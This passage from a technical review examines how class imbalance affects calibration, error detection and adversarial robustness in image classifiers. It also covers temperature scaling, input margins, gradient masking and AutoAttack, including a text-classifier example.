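Chen and Su, like Zhong and colleagues and Islam and colleagues, locate the overconfidence in head classes. Recent papers still repeat similar statements as background. *Rectifying Soft-Label Entangled Bias in Long-Tailed Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes networks as much more confident on head classes than on tail classes, and *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes confidence scores as often correlated with training frequencies. Neither statement compares confidence with accuracy. Other authors warn that the probabilities are least reliable for rare classes, and the best figures for this view come from Li, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy Long-Tailed Classification*, who measured ECE separately for head, medium and tail classes. These are their results for focal loss, a variant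 of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well:

| Classes | CIFAR-10-LT accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-LT ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-LT accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-LT ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 84.8 | 11.7 | 70.3 | 16.0 |
| Medium | 67.9 | 19.7 | 40.7 | 22.3 |
| Tail | 49.1 | 33.3 | 15.9 | 35.0 |

The tail had the highest ECE for all six existing methods they tested, on these two datasets and on ImageNet-LT. They don't state how they grouped the images, but the context implies it was by true class.

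These numbers are compatible with higher confidence on head classes. On CIFAR-10-LT, the overall ECE was 20.1%, close to the average of the three groups' ECEs, so the network was probably overconfident on all three or underconfident on all three. If it was overconfident, its average confidence was about 96% on head images and 82% on tail images. In that case, confidence fell by 14 points from head to tail while accuracy fell by 36, so the network was more overconfident on tail images.

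Part of the tail figure comes from grouping images by true class, which makes even a perfectly calibrated classifier look overconfident on the classes it often misses. The network's overall accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT was 68.6%, so after perfect recalibration its average confidence would also be 68.6%. If its average confidence were the same on every group of images, it would still look overconfident by about 20 points on tail images and underconfident by 16 points on head images. Grouping could therefore account for more than half of the 33-point error on the tail. It cannot explain the error of about 12 points on head images if that error is overconfidence, because grouping makes the network look underconfident there.

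Grouping results by predicted class would show which predictions to trust less, but the published tables don't give signed gaps for this grouping. Predictions of head classes are probably overconfident on a balanced test set, because the class offset and the general tendency to overconfidence both inflate their confidence. For predictions of tail classes, the two causes push confidence in opposite directions, so these predictions could be overconfident or underconfident.

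Li, Han and colleagues also report how often a prediction falls in the right group of classes, even if it names the wrong class. With focal loss on CIFAR-100-LT, the network chose the right class for 42.3% of images and the right group for 55.4%. So 77% of its errors were in the wrong group, compared with about two thirds if errors were spread evenly over three groups of similar size. This figure doesn't show which groups were mistaken for which. In *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, Li and Zhang (2025) introduced the False Head Rate, which measures how often tail images are assigned to head classes. They argue that these errors are often the harmful ones, as when a classifier labels a sick patient healthy.

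### Calibrating with long-tailed validation data

Temperature scaling requires labelled images that the network hasn't trained on. In practice these often come from the same long-tailed collection as the training data, while the test set is balanced. Chen and Su studied this situation by setting aside a fifth of each long-tailed dataset for validation. For CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, this gives about 1,000 validation images of the largest class and 10 of the smallest. A temperature fitted on them reduced the ECE on the balanced test set from 21.79% to 12.24%, so more than half of the error remained.

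Their remedy gives some tail images more weight when fitting the temperature. It describes each class by the mean and spread of its images' features, the values that enter the network's last layer, and assumes these features are normally distributed. Tail classes have too few images for reliable estimates, so the method shifts each one's mean and spread slightly towards those of head classes, especially the ones it most resembles. On CIFAR-100-LT, it shifts "woman" mostly towards "girl" and "boy". Each tail image's weight is its probability under the shifted distribution divided by its probability under the original one, limited to between 0.3 and 5. Head images keep a weight of one. The method then uses the weighted images to fit a single temperature for the whole network.

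This reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10-LT to 9.84% at an imbalance ratio of 100, 3.99% at 50 (against 7.65% for ordinary temperature scaling) and 1.00% at 10 (against 2.23%). On ImageNet-LT, the ECE was 3.45%, against 6.72%.

The theory behind the method conflicts with the derivation of the class offset. Chen and Su assume that the long-tailed and balanced data differ only in their mix of images, so the probability of each class given the image is the same in both. The ambiguous image in the two-class example breaks this assumption, since its probability of belonging to the head class is 0.99 in the long-tailed data and 0.5 in the balanced data. The theory and the derivation agree only for images that could belong to just one class.

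Li and Zhang assume that images within a class don't change, and derive a weight proportional to $1/\pi_i$. An image from the smallest class would then count 100 times as much as one from the largest. Chen and Su limit the weight to 5, so the 10 validation images of the smallest class count for at most 50 images of the largest class, which has about 1,000. Their weights therefore don't recreate a balanced validation set. The improvement seems to come mostly from a higher temperature. The fitted temperature rises as the method borrows more from head classes, and on the dataset with a ratio of 10, too much borrowing made the network underconfident. Which head classes the method borrowed from had a smaller effect. With somewhat more borrowing than in the main experiments, the ECE at a ratio of 100 was 6.97% when similar head classes had more influence and 8.10% when all had the same influence.

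### Can confidence warn of errors?

Confidence can help detect errors only if wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. For example, the iris classifier described earlier is perfectly calibrated but gives every flower the same confidence. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is no better than chance.

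Li, Han and colleagues measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one within each group of classes. With focal loss on CIFAR-100-LT, the figure was 83.7% for head classes, 72.9% for medium classes and 53.3% for tail classes. On ImageNet-LT the tail figure was 43.4%, so for images from rare classes, the network's wrong answers tended to be more confident than its right ones. A class offset that favors head classes would produce this pattern, since it raises the confidence of wrong head answers and lowers that of correct tail answers. The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10-LT, where the tail figure was 85.1%, higher than the figure for head classes.

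The paper's own method combines several classifiers, each of which estimates the evidence for each class and assigns high uncertainty when the total is small. With two classifiers, the method had a lower ECE than focal loss on CIFAR-100-LT tail classes (22.4% vs. 35.0%) but a higher ECE on head classes (27.8% vs. 16.0%). The AUROC on tail classes rose only to 60.0%.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether correcting for class frequencies improves failure prediction. At an imbalance ratio of 100, networks with logit adjustment had an AUROC of 84.5% on CIFAR-10-LT and 78.5% on CIFAR-100-LT over all classes. With a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions, the CIFAR-10-LT network also accepted 70% of the wrong ones. They then added a training method that ranks correct predictions above wrong ones by confidence and works well on balanced data. On long-tailed data, it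 brought little or no improvement and often made failure prediction worse. They suggest that networks learn tail classes so poorly that even correct tail-class predictions have low confidence and are therefore hard to distinguish from errors.

Training for flat minima worked better. Flat minima are settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Combined with logit adjustment on CIFAR-10-LT, this training raised accuracy from 79.0% to 81.4% and AUROC from 84.5% to 86.4%, and lowered the ECE from 10.2% to 7.1%. Flatness here refers to changes in the weights, not in an image's pixels, so these results don't show whether the network also became harder to attack. Even with this training, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 66% of the errors.

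## Evidence that rare classes are easier to attack

A class can have low accuracy under attack because the network misclassifies many of its images even without an attack, or because the images it classifies correctly lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change alters the prediction. Only closeness to the boundary makes a class easier to attack in the strict sense. Boundary error, the share of a class's images that are classified correctly until they are attacked, cannot exceed natural accuracy, so it helps to also divide it by natural accuracy, which gives the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns.

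### Networks without a defence

In undefended networks like the one Wu and colleagues tested, PGD at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 turns every correct prediction into an error, so its success rate is the same for all classes. Each class's boundary error then equals its natural accuracy, which falls from head to tail, so the head classes would look more vulnerable by that measure.

A finer comparison would use the input margin, the size of the smallest change that alters a correct prediction. If correct predictions had smaller margins on rare classes than on frequent ones, rare classes would be easier to attack even where all classes score zero on the standard test. None of the studies discussed here reports margins by class for normally trained networks on long-tailed data.

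The closest available evidence comes from a weaker attack. In *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) attacked CIFAR-10-LT networks with perturbations limited to 2/255. Under this attack, adversarially trained networks were more accurate than normally trained ones overall, but less accurate on the tail classes. So adversarial training can hurt accuracy on rare classes. But because the experiment compares two kinds of training on the same classes, it doesn't show whether a normally trained network's correct answers are more fragile on rare classes than on frequent ones.

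### Adversarially trained networks

Wu and colleagues compared networks trained on balanced and long-tailed CIFAR-10 class by class. In networks adversarially trained on the long-tailed data, both natural and robust accuracy decreased from head to tail classes. Adversarial training also reduced natural accuracy most for the tail classes. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) also reports that, on three imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10, the gap between frequent and rare classes was larger after adversarial training than after normal training, and robust accuracy on the rare classes was very low.

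Wu and colleagues also trained on a smaller balanced set with as many images in total as the long-tailed one. Every class did worse than with the full balanced set. But the head classes were more robust with the long-tailed set than with either balanced set. More data can't explain this for the largest class, which has the same 5,000 images in the long-tailed and full balanced sets. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the network's bias towards predicting head classes, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a head-class image misclassified.

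Their overall figures suggest that imbalance does most of its damage before the attack. These are their results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at four imbalance ratios, with the last two columns calculated from the first two:

| Imbalance ratio | Natural accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Boundary error (points) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
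| 10 | 79.5 | 35.5 | 43.9 | 55 |
| 20 | 74.1 | 32.0 | 42.1 | 57 |
| 50 | 62.3 | 28.2 | 34.2 | 55 |
| 100 | 56.7 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 54 |

As the imbalance ratio rose from 10 to 100, robust accuracy fell by 9.5 points and boundary error fell by 13 points. Boundary error fell because the network gave fewer correct answers before the attack, and the attack overturned about 55% of them at every ratio. The lower boundary error is therefore not evidence that imbalance makes a network safer.

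An average over classes can stay constant while head classes become more robust and tail classes less so, and Wu and colleagues show their per-class results only as plots. More recent figures allow a split. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, report accuracy for all classes and for the 80% of classes with the fewest training images, which is enough to work out the accuracy of the remaining 20%. For standard adversarial training and a PGD attack with 20 steps, the results are:

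| Dataset and imbalance ratio | Classes | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 50 | 2 largest | 96.6 | 78.6 | 17.9 | 19 |
| | 8 smallest | 46.3 | 13.2 | 33.1 | 71 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 10 | 20 largest | 59.5 | 23.6 | 35.9 | 60 |
| | 80 smallest | 38.9 | 13.3 | 25.6 | 66 |
| TinyImageNet-LT, 10 | 40 largest | 51.8 | 16.8 | 35.0 | 68 |
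| | 160 smallest | 30.6 | 7.3 | 23.3 | 76 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, the smaller classes were more vulnerable by every measure. They had more errors before the attack and almost twice the boundary error, and the attack overturned nearly four times the share of their correct answers. On the other two datasets, boundary error was larger for the frequent classes, and the share of correct answers overturned was less than 10 points higher for the other classes. Rare classes in those datasets have lower robust accuracy mainly because the network makes more errors on them even without an attack. The imbalance ratio is 10 on those datasets and 50 on CIFAR-10-LT, which may explain part of the difference.

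The results of Cho and colleagues are consistent with the very rarest classes being easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 correctly classified 12.7% of clean images in the smallest class and 1.0% under PGD. This drop of 11.7 points, the boundary error, is half the 23.4 points for all classes together, but the attack overturned 92% of the correct answers on the smallest class, compared with 44% overall. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10, accuracy on the ten smallest classes fell from 20.4% to 7.7%, a loss of 62% of the correct answers, which is only slightly more than the 59% for all classes.

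In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT, networks often misclassified attacked tail-class images as head classes. A network biased toward head classes also tends to make this mistake on clean tail images, so the attack pushes its predictions further toward classes it already favors.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) ran the code published by Wu and colleagues and found that it cuts the learning rate far faster than their paper describes, so that learning practically stops after 60 of the 80 epochs (passes through the training data). With the schedule described there, robustness on test images declined in the later epochs, so the published numbers are closer to those of a network stopped early. This affects the overall level of robustness reported more than the comparison between classes, but Yue and colleagues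 still called it an open question whether long-tailed data widen the differences in robustness between classes.

### Balanced robustness

All these figures depend on which test images go into the average. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TAET*, propose *balanced robustness*, which gives each class the same weight however many test images it has:

$$\text{balanced robustness} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{m_i}{t_i}$$

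where $C$ is the number of classes, $t_i$ is the number of test images in class $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of these that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On a balanced test set this is the ordinary robust accuracy, so for most of the experiments above the new name changes nothing.

A long-tailed test set can hide how poorly a network withstands attacks on rare classes. Zhao and colleagues' network for CIFAR-10-LT had a balanced robustness of 26%. The two largest classes make up 59% of the training set, so the group averages imply a robust accuracy of about 52% on test images in the same proportions. An operator who looked only at that figure would miss that the network withstood attack on just 13% of the images from the other eight classes. Wang and colleagues' own test set for CIFAR-10-LT was probably long-tailed. For example, their accuracy of 58.63% on dogs equals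 163 out of 278, and cutting the 1,000 test images per class with the training set's imbalance ratio of 10 would leave 278 dogs.

Balanced robustness still mixes errors made before the attack with errors caused by it, and a network can score above zero by ignoring its input. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 skin images in seven diagnostic categories with an imbalance ratio of about 59. A classifier that gives every image the same diagnosis has a balanced accuracy of one seventh, or 14.3%, and no attack can lower it. MART, a variant of adversarial training, had a balanced accuracy of 18.4% on clean images and 15.1% under AutoAttack. The attack overturned less than a fifth of the network's correct answers, but the network was hardly better than a constant diagnosis even on clean images. The method with the highest balanced accuracy under attack fell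 from 48.4% to 21.7%. A low share of overturned answers is therefore a good sign only if the network classifies clean images well.

### Classes also differ on balanced data

The number of training images is not the only source of these differences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet on the ordinary CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in every class. After normal training the error rates on clean images ranged from about 2% to 12%, and the attack at 8/255 fooled the network on every image of every class. After adversarial training the classes differed widely:

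| Class | Natural accuracy, normal training (%) | Natural accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 | 30 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 | 37 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 | 54 |
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 | 73 |

Cats and dogs, the hardest classes for the normal network, lost the most natural accuracy under adversarial training and gained the least robustness. Wu and colleagues likewise found much lower robust accuracy for birds, cats and deer than for other classes on balanced data. In a plot of the network's internal features, these classes were more spread out under attack than the others.

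These differences can distort comparisons between head and tail, because the usual recipe for CIFAR-10-LT always leaves aeroplanes and cars with the most images and ships and trucks with the fewest. Some of the robustness of the two largest classes in Zhao and colleagues' results may therefore come from one of them being cars, rather than from class size. The fixed order can also lead to understating the effect of rarity, since ships are the second rarest class in CIFAR-10-LT but among the most robust on balanced data.

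Comparing the same class with and without imbalance avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues report per-class results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, which leaves about 650 ship images and 1,400 dog images for training. Accuracy on ships was 64.3% on clean images and 17.1% under attack, so the attack overturned 73% of the correct answers, twice the 37% that Xu and colleagues' figures give for balanced data. For dogs, the share of correct answers overturned rose from 54% to 71%. The two groups used somewhat different networks and training settings, and Wang and colleagues probably tested on only 129 ships, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. But these details can't easily explain a doubling for ships. The comparison suggests that correct answers on a class become more fragile when the class becomes rare, although it can't separate the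 effect of being rare relative to other classes from the effect of having fewer images.

For cats, relative frequency mattered more than the number of images. Cats are the fourth-largest class in Wu and colleagues' long-tailed set, with about 1,360 images at an imbalance ratio of 50. The network was still more accurate on cats after training on this set than after training on the balanced set, which has 5,000 cat images. Wu and colleagues attribute this to cats having more images than any of the six smaller classes, which include deer and dogs.

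### A model with two Gaussian classes

Cho and colleagues explain the weakness of tail classes with a model that can be solved exactly. It has a head class labelled $+1$ and a tail class labelled $-1$, and the head class is $r$ times as common. In the one-feature version, each example is a number $x$ drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta$ for the head class or $-\eta$ for the tail class. The classifier predicts "head" if $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. An attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon < \eta$.

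Normal training, in this model, means choosing the threshold with the fewest errors on clean data. That threshold lies where the two classes are equally likely given $x$, after counting the head class $r$ times:

$$r \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(t-\eta)^2\right) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(t+\eta)^2\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t_{\mathrm{nat}} = -\frac{\ln r}{2\eta}$$

With equally common classes the threshold is at zero, halfway between the means. As $r$ grows it moves into the territory of the tail class. Adversarial training means choosing the threshold with the fewest errors under attack. The attacker moves every head example down by $\epsilon$ and every tail example up by $\epsilon$, so the solution is the same as if the means were at $\pm(\eta - \epsilon)$:

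$$t_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\frac{\ln r}{2(\eta - \epsilon)}$$

The denominator is smaller, so the same imbalance shifts this threshold further. For either threshold, the errors on the tail class are

$$\text{clean error} = \Phi(-\eta - t), \qquad \text{attacked error} = \Phi(-(\eta - \epsilon) - t)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Cho and colleagues' theorem gives these errors for any number $n$ of independent features, in which case $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ and $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ replace $\eta$ and $\epsilon$. Both errors rise with $r$ under both kinds of training. A corollary follows at once from the two thresholds: whenever $r$ exceeds 1, the tail class has a higher error under attack after adversarial training than after normal training.

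For $r = 100$, $\eta = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, with one feature, the formulas give these values for the tail class:

| | Threshold | Clean error | Attacked error | Boundary error | Correct answers overturned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes ($r = 1$), either training | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 10 |
| $r = 100$, normal training | −1.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 39 |
| $r = 100$, adversarial training | −2.30 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 54 |

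Most of the tail's extra error under attack is already present on clean data. With normal training, imbalance raises the tail's error under attack by 0.54, of which 0.45 is clean error and 0.10 is boundary error (the parts are rounded). Boundary error is the share of tail examples that lie within $\epsilon$ below the threshold. It grows as the threshold approaches the middle of the tail class, where examples are densest, and shrinks once the threshold has passed it. With normal training and these values of $\eta$ and $\epsilon$, it peaks at an imbalance ratio $r$ of about 43, but the share of correct answers that the attack overturns keeps rising with $r$. The model reproduces the pattern Cho and colleagues measured on the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT, where the boundary error was small and the attack still overturned nearly all the correct answers.

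Adversarial training harms the tail here because it minimizes overall error under attack. On data in the training proportions, it lowers that error from 1.25% to 0.94%. A classifier that always predicts "head" would have an error of 0.99%, so the adversarially trained one gets few tail examples right under attack. On balanced data, its robust accuracy is 55%, against 65% for normal training.

Similar results hold for equally common classes. Xu and colleagues had earlier analysed two such Gaussian classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to classify. Adversarial training again acts as if the means were closer together, and moves the threshold towards the harder class. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) contains a proof that, for classes of unequal size, adversarial training also widens the performance gap and hurts the smaller class. In both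 settings the classes start out unequal, and bringing the means closer together increases the effect of that inequality.

Imbalance does far less damage when the classes are easy to tell apart. In the example above, they overlap heavily. With four features instead of one and everything else unchanged, the tail's clean error after normal training drops from 0.51 to 0.01. Its error under attack is 0.11 after normal training and 0.20 after adversarial training. The corollary still holds with four features.

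The model also leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, which is that it changes the features a real network learns. The model's two classifiers weight all features equally and differ only in the threshold. Because their features differ, adversarially trained networks keep some robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas normally trained networks have none in any class. The corollary therefore narrowly fails in practice at that limit, where Cho and colleagues' adversarially trained networks still classified 1% to 2% of attacked images from the smallest class correctly. Their experiment at 2/255 agrees with the corollary, but it may overstate the harm. If they trained at their usual limit of 8/255, the network learned to resist a much stronger attack than the one it faced in the test.

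## How confidence relates to distance from the decision boundary

In the Gaussian model of Cho and colleagues, an attack overturns a correct answer if the example lies within $\epsilon$ of the threshold, no matter how confident the classifier is. In a neural network, too, confidence and distance from the boundary are separate quantities, related by how steeply the logits change with the image.

### Two margins

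The *logit margin* of an image $x$ with true class $y$ is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x)$$

It is positive if the network classifies the image correctly. In the same notation, the input margin, or smallest change that alters a correct prediction, has the size

$$r(x) = \min \{ \|\delta\| : m(x+\delta) \le 0 \}$$

An attack with limit $\epsilon$ can succeed only if $r(x) \le \epsilon$.

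The logit margin $m$ largely determines confidence in a correct answer. With two classes, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so a margin of 2 gives 0.88. With ten classes, the same margin gives between 0.45 and 0.88, depending on how far the remaining logits lie below the top one.

Now suppose that the logit margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the image. After a perturbation $\delta$ it is still at least $m(x) - L\|\delta\|$, which is positive as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $m(x)/L$. Therefore

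$$r(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

The number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. Confidence tells us about the numerator of this bound and nothing about the denominator.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version in which $L$ has to hold only in a ball around the image, and the guarantee applies only within that ball. They preferred a local $L$ because an ideal robust classifier would be almost flat within each class and change sharply between classes, so a global $L$ would reflect only the sharp transitions. Their proof assumes smooth functions, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the result to networks with ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at some points.

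The bound can be very loose in practice. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, computed a global $L$ by combining bounds for the separate layers. For a small image network with ordinary training, the guaranteed distance was about 80 times smaller than the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. They estimated that combining the layer bounds contributed a factor of 39.9 to this gap and that using a global slope instead of a local one contributed a factor of 1.13. The remaining factor of 1.82 was the gap between the local bound and the perturbation. Since most of the looseness came from the difficulty of computing $L$, the ratio of logit margin to local slope may approximate the input margin much better than the computed guarantee does.

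Ordinary networks can have a very large logit margin and a tiny input margin. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) found that a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a median confidence above 0.99999 and a median gap of 14.4 between its two highest logits. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack of size 8/255 fools such networks on practically every image. If it overturns a correct answer with a logit margin of 14.4, then $L$ must be at least 14.4 divided by 8/255, or 459.

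Within one network, the logit margin can still show which images lie closer to the boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that the logit margin correlates with distance to the boundary in many robust networks, possibly because distances between the networks' internal features roughly preserve distances between nearby images. The correlation was weak in two of the networks. It requires $L$ to be similar from image to image, so comparing head and tail images would also require $L$ to be similar for both groups. The correlation doesn't justify comparing logit margins between networks, because their logits may differ in scale.

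### A linear example

For linear classifiers the bound is exact, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out. Suppose a two-class classifier's logit margin is 0.1 times the sum of its 100 inputs. An attacker who can change every input by up to $\epsilon$ can lower the logit margin by up to $100 \times 0.1 \times \epsilon = 10\epsilon$, so $L$ is 10. An example with a logit margin of 2 therefore has an input margin of 2/10, or 0.2 per input.

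Multiplying both logits by a constant multiplies the logit margin and $L$ equally:

| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | $L$ | Confidence | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 0.9975 | 0.2 |

Two classifiers can also have equal confidence but different input margins. A second classifier might use only one of the 100 inputs, with a weight of 1. If that input is 2, the logit margin is again 2 and the confidence is 0.88. But $L$ is 1, so the attacker has to change the input by 2, ten times as much as before. The first classifier is easier to attack because small changes to many inputs add up.

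### Temperature scaling leaves every adversarial example in place

Dividing all logits by one positive number $T$ never changes the predicted class, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) notes. The proof takes one line. For any two classes $i$ and $j$ and any $T > 0$,

$$z_i(x) > z_j(x) \iff \frac{z_i(x)}{T} > \frac{z_j(x)}{T}$$

so the class with the highest logit stays the same, and softmax gives the highest probability to the class with the highest logit. This is true for every possible input, including every attacked image $x + \delta$. If a perturbation fools the network before temperature scaling, it fools it afterwards, and no new perturbation starts to work. Natural accuracy, robust accuracy and every input margin stay exactly as they were.

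The single temperature that Islam and colleagues fitted on CIFAR-100-LT therefore removed most of the measured miscalibration but left the vulnerability unchanged. The argument also applies to methods that choose a different temperature for each image, such as the one in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022). The clean and attacked images may get different temperatures, but neither temperature changes the order of the logits.

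### Corrections that can move the boundary

The proof fails if different classes get different temperatures. Islam and colleagues divide the logit of the most frequent class by 2.11 and that of the rarest by 2.02. Logits of 4.0 and 3.9 would then become 1.90 and 1.93, changing the prediction from the frequent class to the rare one. When the logits are negative, the same temperatures favour the frequent class.

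Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty estimates, vector scaling can correct class-dependent miscalibration that a single temperature cannot. The per-class parameters can also change predictions and input margins.

Adding an offset to one class's logit can make examples of that class harder to attack and examples of the other class easier to attack. In the linear example, adding 1 to the logit of the wrong class lowers the logit margin from 2 to 1 and the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. Halving the logits gave the same confidence, but the offset leaves $L$ at 10, so the input margin falls from 0.2 to 0.1. For an example of the other class that also had a logit margin of 2, the offset raises the logit margin to 3 and the input margin to 0.3. Subtracting $\log \pi_i$ to correct for class frequencies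 is an offset of this kind, so in a linear classifier it would reduce the input margin of head examples and increase that of tail examples.

Retraining can change both the slope of the logit differences and the position of the boundary. Cross-entropy falls as the logit margin grows, and a network can increase that margin by scaling up its logits without moving any image further from the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore add a penalty on the slope of the logit differences. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead add an amount proportional to $L$ and to a chosen distance $c$ to every logit except the true class's during training. This amount grows with the logits, so scaling them up lowers the loss only on images whose logit margin already guarantees safety up to distance $c$. If $c$ is too large, the loss is lowest for a network that predicts the same class for every image.

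### Why an attack can fail although adversarial examples exist

Rescaling the logits cannot change true robust accuracy, but it can change the accuracy measured under a particular attack. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

$$\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{CE}} = (p_y - 1)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network assigns the true class a probability $p_y$ close to one, every other $p_i$ is close to zero, so both terms nearly vanish.

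A small gradient does not by itself weaken an attack that limits the change to each pixel separately, because PGD then uses only the gradient's sign. In the linear example, tripling the logits shrinks the gradient for each input from 0.012 to 0.0007, but the attack takes the same steps. The attack fails when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. Multiplying the logits in the example by 100 raises the logit margin to 200 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which the computer stores as zero. The gradient is then zero for every input and PGD has no direction to move in, even though changing every input by slightly more than 0.2 would still alter the prediction.

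This is a form of *gradient masking*, in which a network appears robust because attacks that follow its gradients miss adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation limit. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports it in a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% accuracy on clean images. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%. Nearly all entries of the gradient were exactly zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective.

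Croce and Hein also proposed an attack loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, the *difference of logits ratio*. With $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator of the loss is the logit margin. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss doesn't change. When the first class is correct, for example, the loss is −2/3 both for logits of 4, 2 and 1 and for logits of 400, 200 and 100. The attacker tries to raise the loss above zero, which happens only when the network's answer is wrong. An attack using a version of this loss that targets specific wrong classes reduced the published defence's accuracy to 41.16%.

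AutoAttack combines the attack that uses the new loss with three others: one that uses cross-entropy, one that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 networks from published defences. The cross-entropy attack left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best of the four did, while the attack with the new loss left it less than 12 points higher on every network.

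Very low confidence can also weaken an attack. Wu and colleagues rescaled the logits of an adversarially trained network for long-tailed CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same, but accuracy under PGD was lowest near the original scale and rose when the logits were made larger or smaller. With very small logits, all class probabilities are nearly equal, so the gradient no longer gives more weight to the wrong classes that are closest to overtaking the true one. The gradient with respect to the network's last features then points in the same direction for every image of a class, and repeated attack steps add little to the first.

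This matters for long-tailed data because some corrections for imbalance change the size of the logits. When Wu and colleagues divided each class's last-layer weights by a power of its number of training images, accuracy under PGD rose from 29.30% to 39.05%. Under AutoAttack it rose only from 28.15% to 28.23%, so almost none of the gain under PGD was a real improvement in robustness.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found the same illusion in text classifiers, where attacks replace words or characters. They took a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative and changed only its temperature, to make it extremely confident. Its accuracy under one word-replacement attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. When the attacker instead fitted a sensible temperature to a copy of the network, searched for adversarial reviews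 on the copy, and used them against the overconfident original, accuracy fell back to 17.82%.

Fitting the temperature to clean reviews was not always enough for an extremely underconfident version of the network. Under a character-level attack, that version's accuracy was 32.18% before the fitting and 31.52% after it, compared with 20.11% for the unmodified network. Choosing the temperature that made the attack most effective lowered the accuracy to 21.98%.

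### Confidence on clean and on attacked inputs

Calibration figures normally describe confidence on clean inputs, which can be quite different from confidence after an attack. In the linear example, changing every input by 0.2 in the worst direction gives each class a probability of 0.5. A change of 0.4 gives the wrong class a logit lead of 2, so the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one, at 0.88. Tripling the logits would raise that confidence to 0.9975. Temperature therefore affects how confident the classifier is in its wrong answers, but not which inputs it misclassifies.

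Raina and colleagues measured their unmodified network's confidence on clean and attacked reviews. On clean reviews, its average confidence was 97.1% and its accuracy was 89.0%, a gap of 8 points. Under another word-replacement attack, its confidence was 86.0% and its accuracy was 20.4%, a gap of 66 points. Temperature scaling cannot close the second gap, because with two classes the confidence in the predicted class is always at least 50%, well above the 20.4% accuracy.

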